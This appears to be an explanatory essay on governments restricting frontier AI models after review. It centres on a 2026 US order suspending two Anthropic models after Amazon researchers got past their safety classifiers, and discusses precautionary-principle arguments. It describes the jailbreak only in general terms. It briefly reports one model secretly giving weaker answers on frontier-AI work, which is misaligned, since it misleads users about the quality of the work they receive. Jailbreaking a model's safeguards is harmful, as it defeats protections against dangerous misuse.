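# Restricting Frontier AI Models After They Have Passed Government Safety Review

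## What it means to approve a technology and then restrict it

Governments review many technologies before the public may use them, and occasionally restrict one that their own reviewers have cleared. Such a measure is a post-approval restriction, which can be a recall, a suspension, a new condition of use, or a limit on who may have the product. Drug and aviation regulators have imposed these restrictions for decades. The issue arose for artificial intelligence in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after their launch. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

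### Approval in drugs and aviation

A regulator who approves a drug makes a judgement on limited evidence. An agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration assesses whether the maker's trials show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. Trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands of people. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular liver injury, the true rate of that injury, *p*, could still be about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no case, (1 − *p*)^3000, is about 5 percent. If a million people then take the drug, a thousand may suffer an injury that never appeared in the trials. Later users will also include people who are older or sicker than the trial volunteers, or who take other medicines.

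Aircraft certification has the same gap. The manufacturer shows by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that a design meets the airworthiness standards, but the test aircraft fly thousands of hours, while airlines will fly the design for millions.

For this reason, neither kind of regulator treats its approval as final. Manufacturers must keep reporting serious side effects or failures after the product is in use, and the regulator can still change the terms of the approval or withdraw it. A later restriction need not mean that the approval was a mistake, since both decisions may have been correct given what the regulator knew at the time.

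### Forms and triggers of restriction

Restrictions differ a good deal in how much they take away. The table runs from the mildest to the strongest.

| Form | Drugs and aircraft | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A stronger warning on a drug's label | A public notice that users can get round the model's refusals |
| New condition | An order to inspect or replace a part before the next flight | An extra filter, or longer storage of user records so that the company can trace misuse |
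| Limited user group | Sale only through registered prescribers | Access only for vetted organisations, or only for one country's nationals |
| Suspension | Grounding of an aircraft type until the maker fixes a fault | Shutdown of the model while officials investigate |
| Recall | Removal from the market and return of stock | Permanent withdrawal of the model |

The ranking is rough because a formally mild measure can have severe effects. The June directive, as written, limited who could use the models. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic called this a recall, but "suspension" is more accurate because access later returned.

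The most obvious reason for a government to reopen an approval is new evidence of harm, such as a cluster of injuries, a crash, or (for a model) a working demonstration of misuse. A regulator can also come to see old evidence differently, as when a better statistical method or a second reader finds a danger in the trial data that the first reader missed. And circumstances can change while the product and the evidence about it stay the same. When a safer drug comes on the market, the risk of the old one is no longer worth taking. With a model, criminals may learn to use it better, or a customer may connect it to tools that the reviewers never saw it use. Changed circumstances can also weaken the case for a restriction, because restricting one model protects people less once rival models can do the same things.

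### What "approved" means for a frontier model

Reviewers of a frontier model have to judge its safeguards as well as the model itself. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, monitoring and classifiers, that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking a specific behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. A reviewer who cleared Fable 5 was in large part clearing its system of classifiers. According to the newsletter AI Central's *Grounded*, these classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice when this happened.

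It is not obvious that anyone cleared the model. The United States does not license frontier models, and people use the word "approved" for different things. They may mean that government evaluators tested the model, that the developer released it and the government did not object, or that an office with some authority expressly said it could be released. Ticong (2026) reported this last kind of approval in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* on July 1, when the suspension ended.

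Here "approval" means that a government reviewer has cleared a product. For American frontier models, this has meant that the government tested the model and published no objection, which is weaker than approving a drug. When the government publishes no objection, its evaluators may have been satisfied, but they may equally have run out of time, tested for one kind of danger and not another, or had doubts but no power to act on them. Outsiders usually cannot tell which.

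Anthropic and US officials give different accounts of whether Fable 5 was approved before its launch. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch it spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. Officials told the news site Axios that the company had ignored the June 2 executive order, which called for government oversight on a supposedly voluntary basis, and had released Fable 5 without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The clearinghouse that could have given such approval did not yet exist, and Anthropic had not waited for it.

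These accounts are compatible, because government testers could have worked on a model that no government office signed off on. If approval requires a signature, the June directive was not a post-approval restriction. It was a post-approval restriction in the weaker sense used here, if Anthropic's description of the testing is right.

The two sides also differ on what triggered the directive. Officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, which would be new evidence. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If Anthropic is right, the government had learned nothing important about Fable 5 that it could not have known on launch day, and had at most changed its mind about how much a known weakness mattered. A government may change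 its mind, but it then owes a different explanation than if the facts had changed.

### Government restrictions and developers' own decisions

Companies also restrict their own models. On September 30, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but did not release it to the general public. According to the AFP text in Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The group came from Google's own Fairwind Program, which the company's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a trusted circle of cloud customers, government agencies and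 security partners.

The limit did not last long. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. The headline, that the model was now available for everyone, slightly overstated this. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* noted that only paying subscribers could use it in the app and in search at that point.

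This is a staged release, in which a developer gives a model first to a small vetted group and only later to the public. It resembles the "limited user group" in the table, except that Google chose the group and the date and could change either. Google was under no order and had no official decision to challenge in court. Developers also alter their limits after launch. Fable 5 was at first designed to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier models. Developers found this within hours, and AI Central reports that Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make every such fallback visible, though the restriction stayed in place. None of these limits counts as a post-approval restriction, because no government imposed them.

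A government can also ask a developer to withdraw a model, which falls between a developer's own decision and a formal order. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says the White House spent much of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and turned to export controls only when that failed. If Anthropic had agreed, the public record would show a developer's decision, and the government would have got most of what it wanted without naming a legal basis. A count of formal orders therefore probably understates how often governments restrict models, and there may be no document to examine for the cases that never became orders.

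### Hosted models and published weights

How much a restriction can achieve depends on where the model's weights are stored. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests that customers send over the internet, so it can withdraw the model by no longer answering them. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central, requests to either model returned an error that pointed the user to Opus 4.8. The withdrawal took less than five hours worldwide, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and people's homes.

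A company that hosts its model can easily switch it off for everybody. Switching it off for only some people is harder, because the company must know who its users are, and software firms do not ordinarily check a customer's nationality. A shutdown also does not undo earlier use. Someone who used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software before the shutdown still knows about the flaw afterward.

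When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on their own hardware. A government can order the developer to take the file down and forbid companies within its reach to offer the model as a service, which would slow the spread somewhat, but it has no practical way to reach copies on private disks and foreign servers. The developer's classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so they don't cover those copies, and a moderately skilled user can retrain the weights until the model stops refusing. Of the five forms in the table, only the warning works about as well as before.

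The timing of a decision therefore matters far more for published weights than for hosted models. If a government wrongly allows a hosted model, it can correct the error in an evening, though it cannot repair harm already done. If it wrongly suspends one, it can restore access after some weeks of disruption, as the US government did with Fable 5. Publishing weights cannot be undone, so any restriction meant to keep certain users from obtaining the model has to be imposed before publication.

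### Precaution, and four positions

People who want to restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before science has established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes in full the two wordings that dominate the literature. At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". In 1998, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference agreed on a stronger wording. It says that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures "should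 be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links, and that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. Wingspread thus creates a duty to act, whereas Rio only rules out one reason for delay. Wingspread also doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It does require the process to be open, informed and democratic, to include those whom the decision may affect, and to consider the full range of alternatives, including no action.

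Both wordings come from environmental policy, and neither was written with approved products in mind. They still show that anyone proposing a precautionary rule has to settle how bad the harm must be (the damage condition), how well supported the threat must be (the knowledge condition), and what should then be done (the remedy). Approval makes it less clear who bears the burden of proof. A drug company bears it before approval and meets it by submitting its trials. If new doubts arise afterwards, one can argue either that the company must meet the burden again or that it has already done so and the government must now make the case. The European Union's definition, which Ekman quotes in *Precautionary principle*, helps somewhat because it treats precaution as provisional. Under it, an action that might cause harm should not go ahead while scientists disagree about it, but the decision can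 be reviewed as more information arrives. A restriction on those terms would last only while the doubt behind it remained.

These disagreements lead to four positions on restricting frontier models. The first is that a government may restrict a model its reviewers have cleared if the model could cause a catastrophe, even a very improbable one. The second is that the restriction should depend on the stakes and the state of knowledge, so that a warning requires little evidence and a recall requires a great deal, with weaker evidence accepted as the possible harm grows. The third is that a model that has passed review should stay available until somebody shows that it does harm. The fourth is that no restriction is justified, however strong the evidence, unless a statute already specifies who may impose it, on what grounds and by what procedure.

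## The American restrictions of June 2026 on Anthropic and OpenAI models

The US government held back frontier models for the first time between June 9 and July 9, 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing two newly released models to foreign nationals, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model to only a few customers at first. The table shows who could use each model from each date.

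| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected partners | Unreleased |
| June 12, evening | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| June 26 | No customers | Selected US organisations | Selected partners |
| July 1 | The public | Selected organisations | Selected partners |
| July 9 | The public | Selected organisations | The public |

Most of the evidence about the private conversations comes from officials and company insiders who spoke anonymously and had an interest in how the story was told.

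### The launch and the reviews before it

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April and described it as too dangerous for public release, as Albergotti (2026) recalls in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The model was dangerous because it was good at finding flaws in software, an ability that attackers could use as readily as defenders. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that were to use the model for defence.

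Anthropic released the June models under a similar plan. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer. The company says it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards.

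A week before the launch, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review scheme. Developers would let the government examine "covered frontier models", those the government designates for early review, for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order also disclaimed any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Agencies had not built the scheme by June 9. Even a 30-day review starting the day he signed the order would have run until July 2.

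Anthropic and the administration dispute whether anyone in government approved Fable 5 before its launch. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic claimed only joint testing. A source close to the company went a little further in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 launch date several times and the government had not objected. By June 15, Anthropic was claiming explicit approval to deploy the model, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026).

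Explicit approval would contradict the officials' account that nobody signed off on the release, whereas joint testing or a lack of objection would not. Axios does not name the office that gave the approval, and Anthropic's written statements of June 12 and June 30 mention testing before the launch but no approval.

An official also said, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the night of June 12, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' report of the following day places that effort on Friday, June 12, three days after the models were released on June 9. The request therefore doesn't show that Anthropic launched over a known objection, and it is weak evidence of what the government thought of Fable 5 at launch.

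Part of the confusion may come from the number of offices involved. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that the officials who received the later warning about Fable 5 had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. One part of the government could therefore have tested the model for weeks while another first heard of its weaknesses from an outside company.

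### Amazon's report and the order of June 12

That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models through its cloud service. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way Amazon researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice and that it keeps such discussions private.

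Anthropic's second description of the Amazon report was somewhat less reassuring than its first. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It maintains that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained.

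Accounts of Friday's attempt to have the model withdrawn differ too. An official told Axios that the two sides talked for hours early in the day. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. Before the written order arrived, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction. He told Amodei that the problem needed a quick solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

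The letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., required a licence for foreign use rather than forbidding it outright. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had to apply before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered "deemed exports", the export-law term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It was in force until further notice, with financial and civil penalties for non-compliance. A congressional letter of June 18 from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis.

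Anthropic said it could not check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and officials appear to have intended this. According to the US official, Amodei realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded from the first reports that the shutdown was intended. If the official's account is right, the nationality rule was a way of taking the models away from Americans as well, and Anthropic could hardly have read the order more narrowly.

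The Amazon report explains the order against Fable 5 better than the order against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and whose users Anthropic had already selected. An earlier dispute may explain the Mythos 5 order. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked the access without needing a threat.

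Nolan writes that, according to Semafor, officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Actual misuse would justify a restriction far better than a researchers' demonstration does. However, Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. That statement is hard to reconcile with the telecom episode, unless it refers only to the talks about Fable 5.

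### What the government wanted, and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave two explanations of what would end the suspension. On June 12, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If a model can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, a delay gives defenders time to repair the most important ones first. The same argument applies to rival models, and an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. The official said that models already on the market were below that level and posed no comparable threat.

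David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the other explanation on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible.

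These explanations imply different conditions for ending the suspension. If the government needed time to secure its own systems, no change Anthropic made to the model could have ended the suspension early, but if the jailbreak was the problem, fixing it should have been enough. The controls ended after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made commitments about its future conduct, which fits Sacks's version better. The quoted parts of Lutnick's letters about the model's return do not mention the government's defences.

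Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It mainly objected to the standard, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could release no new frontier models, because no developer can rule out such jailbreaks. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first maintained that "this is not a real issue", but a source close to Anthropic said that the company never refused to resolve the matter.

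Both sides agree that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible when it released the model. An official complained to Axios that it had gone ahead anyway, and Anthropic had acknowledged the possibility at launch. The two sides disagree about how much this particular jailbreak let an attacker do, and how quickly a company should act while that is still uncertain. The administration's complaint about speed has some force even if Anthropic was right about what the jailbreak allowed. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said that there would have been no order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" at once. But a company can hardly judge a threat in 90 minutes if nobody will tell it what the threat is, so the complaint also depends on whose account of that Friday is correct.

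### The talks and the terms of the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. Over the following weeks they met officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several White House offices. The US official who described the talks to Axios said that Anthropic at first wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and the NSA found those changes insufficient, so Anthropic made more. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

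Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there were "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials and Anthropic could judge each organisation on a list of Mythos 5 users, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone who signed up, and its safety depended on the classifiers that Amazon had got round.

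The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. The model had been available for a little over three days before the shutdown, which lasted nearly nineteen days.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise and block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. However, the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

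The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which does not say how many attempts it tested or how much they differed from Amazon's original prompts. The figure also covers only one technique. A classifier that reliably blocks a known method may be much less effective against a new one, and Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes. Both could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but too weak for a model with these abilities. In that case, CAISI's praise would not settle whether the June order was justified. If CAISI instead thought the original safeguards were adequate, the judgment of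 the government's own testers would undercut the case for the suspension. CAISI's verdict is known only from Anthropic and an unnamed official, and neither account includes the test results.

Lutnick attached conditions to the model's return. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. These are lasting duties, and none is specific to the jailbreak that prompted the order.

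Anthropic's own list is longer. The company promised to give designated government partners early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff helping to test them. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, show it threat reports before publication, set aside computing power for government research, and work with other companies on a scale of jailbreak severity. Anthropic says the list combines work it was already doing with new proposals, so the list doesn't show how much the government gained through the suspension. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on July 2 that the Commerce Department retained the power to pull back access.

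### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own release during these talks. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now handled models of that calibre this way.

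The request was not an order, and GPT-5.6 had not yet been released, so this was not a post-approval restriction. The difference may have mattered little in practice. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. One source told Axios that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* relays a harsher account, that Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without prior approval. Altman would have known that, according to officials, Anthropic had turned down a request and received an order the same day. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic affair.

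OpenAI began the limited release on June 26 with three versions of the model, of which Sol is the most powerful. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and only informed officials. But Associated Press (2026) described the partners as approved by the administration, and Peers, in *Trump's Burdensome AI Regulation; Apple's Price Hike*, wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Altman's remark on X supports these press accounts. According to TechCentral, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." About 20 such customers were on Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest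 model yet*.

Sol was not dangerous enough to hold back under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI said the model did not cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's framework for hazardous abilities. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

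OpenAI measured Sol against an absolute level of danger, while the government apparently compared it with Mythos. OpenAI's own results give the government some support on that comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Both parties could have been right about the facts, because a model can match Mythos Preview on a benchmark and still fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

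CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. The limited phase had lasted thirteen days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had predicted to his staff. On the day of the release, he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the government but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer.

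### Who decides on access

A White House official rejected the term "green light". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the GPT-5.6 decision, the official said that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

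These statements do not conflict if read literally. Fable 5 was under a Commerce Department licence requirement, so its return needed approval. GPT-5.6 was under no order, and OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request. But according to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the model "tested and approved" before release. Even if officials described the process as voluntary, companies could still treat it as compulsory because they had seen what happened in June.

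In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. By this account, both partner lists now needed the government's approval, although the White House called participation voluntary.

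Quartz (2026), summarising the same CNBC report, described the administration as still moving to take control. It said a new programme, Gold Eagle, would create a central body with authority over which partners joined each release. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the two summaries differ on whether the system was already in force. Both report that companies would need the government's approval for their partners. Such a requirement would go beyond the June 2 order as published, which set up a review of models and disclaimed any licensing power.

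The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, because the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, since OpenAI also changed its plans and openly said it disliked the arrangement it had accepted. But the argument rests on two models and a few unnamed sources. It would be easier to judge if a company had refused a request after June, because the outcome would help show whether refusal brings penalties.

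### What remains unpublished

The most important missing document is the directive itself. The public knows it from Anthropic's summary, extracts that reporters obtained, and an official's confirmation in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the full text might add little about the evidence. But it would show exactly what grounds Lutnick claimed and whether he told Anthropic how the restriction could end.

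The reasons for lifting the controls are almost as unclear. Sexton complains that the administration neither explained the decision nor said which changes had made the model safe. Anthropic described its new classifier, but only the government can say whether that was why it lifted the controls.

The rules for future models are also secret. On August 4 the White House went over its finished review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Participating companies may learn the standards, but their customers would not, nor would researchers who might want to check whether officials apply them evenly.

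The day before, five senators had written to the administration about the June restrictions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to a real security concern but objected to a process that outsiders could not predict. They asked, among other things, which officials make these decisions, how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

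## The view that a possible catastrophe is reason enough

If a possible catastrophe is reason enough to restrict a model, the government may act on any jailbreak that could lead to one, however isolated the jailbreak and however unlikely the catastrophe. It then does not have to draw the line that the five senators asked about. American officials did not go this far in June, since they pointed to a particular weakness in Fable 5. But the view has serious arguments behind it, and it would spare governments from estimating probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

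### The catastrophe principle

The philosopher Neil Manson formulated the view precisely in 2002, in order to reject it. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, he argued that every precautionary rule combines a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, and requires the remedy whenever an activity meets both conditions.

As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Manson could make different rules by changing the parts. A mild rule might require a public warning when several studies suggest that a model gives bad medical advice. A far stronger rule results if the damage is a catastrophe and the knowledge condition is mere epistemic possibility, meaning only that nothing we know rules the catastrophe out. Manson called this the catastrophe principle.

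That definition doesn't specify a remedy, but few remedies would satisfy it. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, and repairing the damage afterwards. For a frontier model, these could mean withdrawing it, adding a classifier, strengthening hospital and bank software before release, and setting aside money for victims. A classifier makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so a model with one still meets the knowledge condition. Stronger software and a compensation fund also leave a catastrophe possible. A government that applied the principle consistently would therefore have to withdraw the model.

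### The parallel with Pascal's wager

The reasoning behind the principle has the same structure as Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. The table sets out both choices.

| Choice | If God exists, or the model would cause a catastrophe | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Infinite gain | Finite cost |
| Do not believe | Infinite loss | Finite gain |
| Restrict the model | Finite cost | Finite cost |
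| Leave it available | Infinite loss | Finite gain |

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing an infinitely bad outcome. The expected loss from leaving it available is *p* times infinity, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected loss from restricting it is finite, however useful the model would have been. The comparison is the same however small *p* is, so nobody has to work out its value.

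Pascal offered prudential reasons for believing in God rather than evidence that God exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* stresses. A government could reason the same way about restricting a model it believes is safe. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, uses arguments parallel to those of Pascal and William James to defend precaution against global catastrophes. Haller argues that people have prudential reasons for precaution even if they are unmoved by the claim that we have an ethical duty to avoid catastrophe whatever the cost, and even if they do not believe the uncertain models that predict disaster.

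This separation of belief from action is sound, and doctors rely on it. Rendall's workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) describes a doctor treating moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. Another has a 90 percent chance of clearing it up and a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. The doctor should prescribe the weaker drug, even though the other would probably give the best result. Likewise, a government can be right to withhold a model even when reviewers are right that it is probably safe.

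But the example does not fully support the catastrophe principle, because 10 percent is a high risk of death. If the risk were one in a billion, most patients would presumably take the stronger drug. An advocate of the principle needs to explain why catastrophes differ from other bad outcomes, so that even a tiny probability of one should decide the matter.

### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues from the mathematics of ruin that a possible catastrophe is reason enough for precaution. Ruin is a loss that cannot be recovered, such as the extinction of a species. A gambler who loses half his money can keep betting and may make up the loss over many bets. If he loses everything, he has to stop, even if his later bets would have paid well on average.

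Suppose an action carries a 0.1 percent chance of ruin. If people take this risk *n* times independently, the chance of surviving every time is 0.999^*n*, and the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Number of times | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Each gamble looks reasonable on its own, and anyone who accepts one has no obvious reason to refuse the next, since the odds are the same. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

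Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm is literally infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time that it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever has no finite total. On this measure, destroying all of humanity is worse than ten times destroying a tenth of it, because survivors of a partial disaster would still have a future. They add that we can't wait for evidence, because there would be no clear evidence of ruin until it happened. Their example is the financial crisis of 2008, when people were misled by relying on data going back to the 1980s that showed a long period of stability.

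Taleb and colleagues apply this argument only to harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as the end of human life. In other cases, such as cigarettes before the evidence was conclusive, they would weigh precaution against other considerations. They would severely restrict genetically modified organisms but regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

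By that standard, much of what a software attacker could do with a frontier model falls outside the argument. An attack that shut down hospitals would be terrible, but people could restore the hospitals. Anyone applying the ruin argument to a model has to explain how that model could contribute to an irreversible global catastrophe, perhaps an engineered pandemic.

The arithmetic also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Taleb and colleagues draw. It assumes that every release carries the same risk. If each release were half as risky as the one before, starting at 0.1 percent, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 0.2 percent, however many releases followed. The 63 percent figure is a reason to limit the total risk from all releases, but a government can do that only if it has some idea of how risky each one is, and knowing only that a catastrophe is possible is not enough.

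### When the remedy could also be catastrophic

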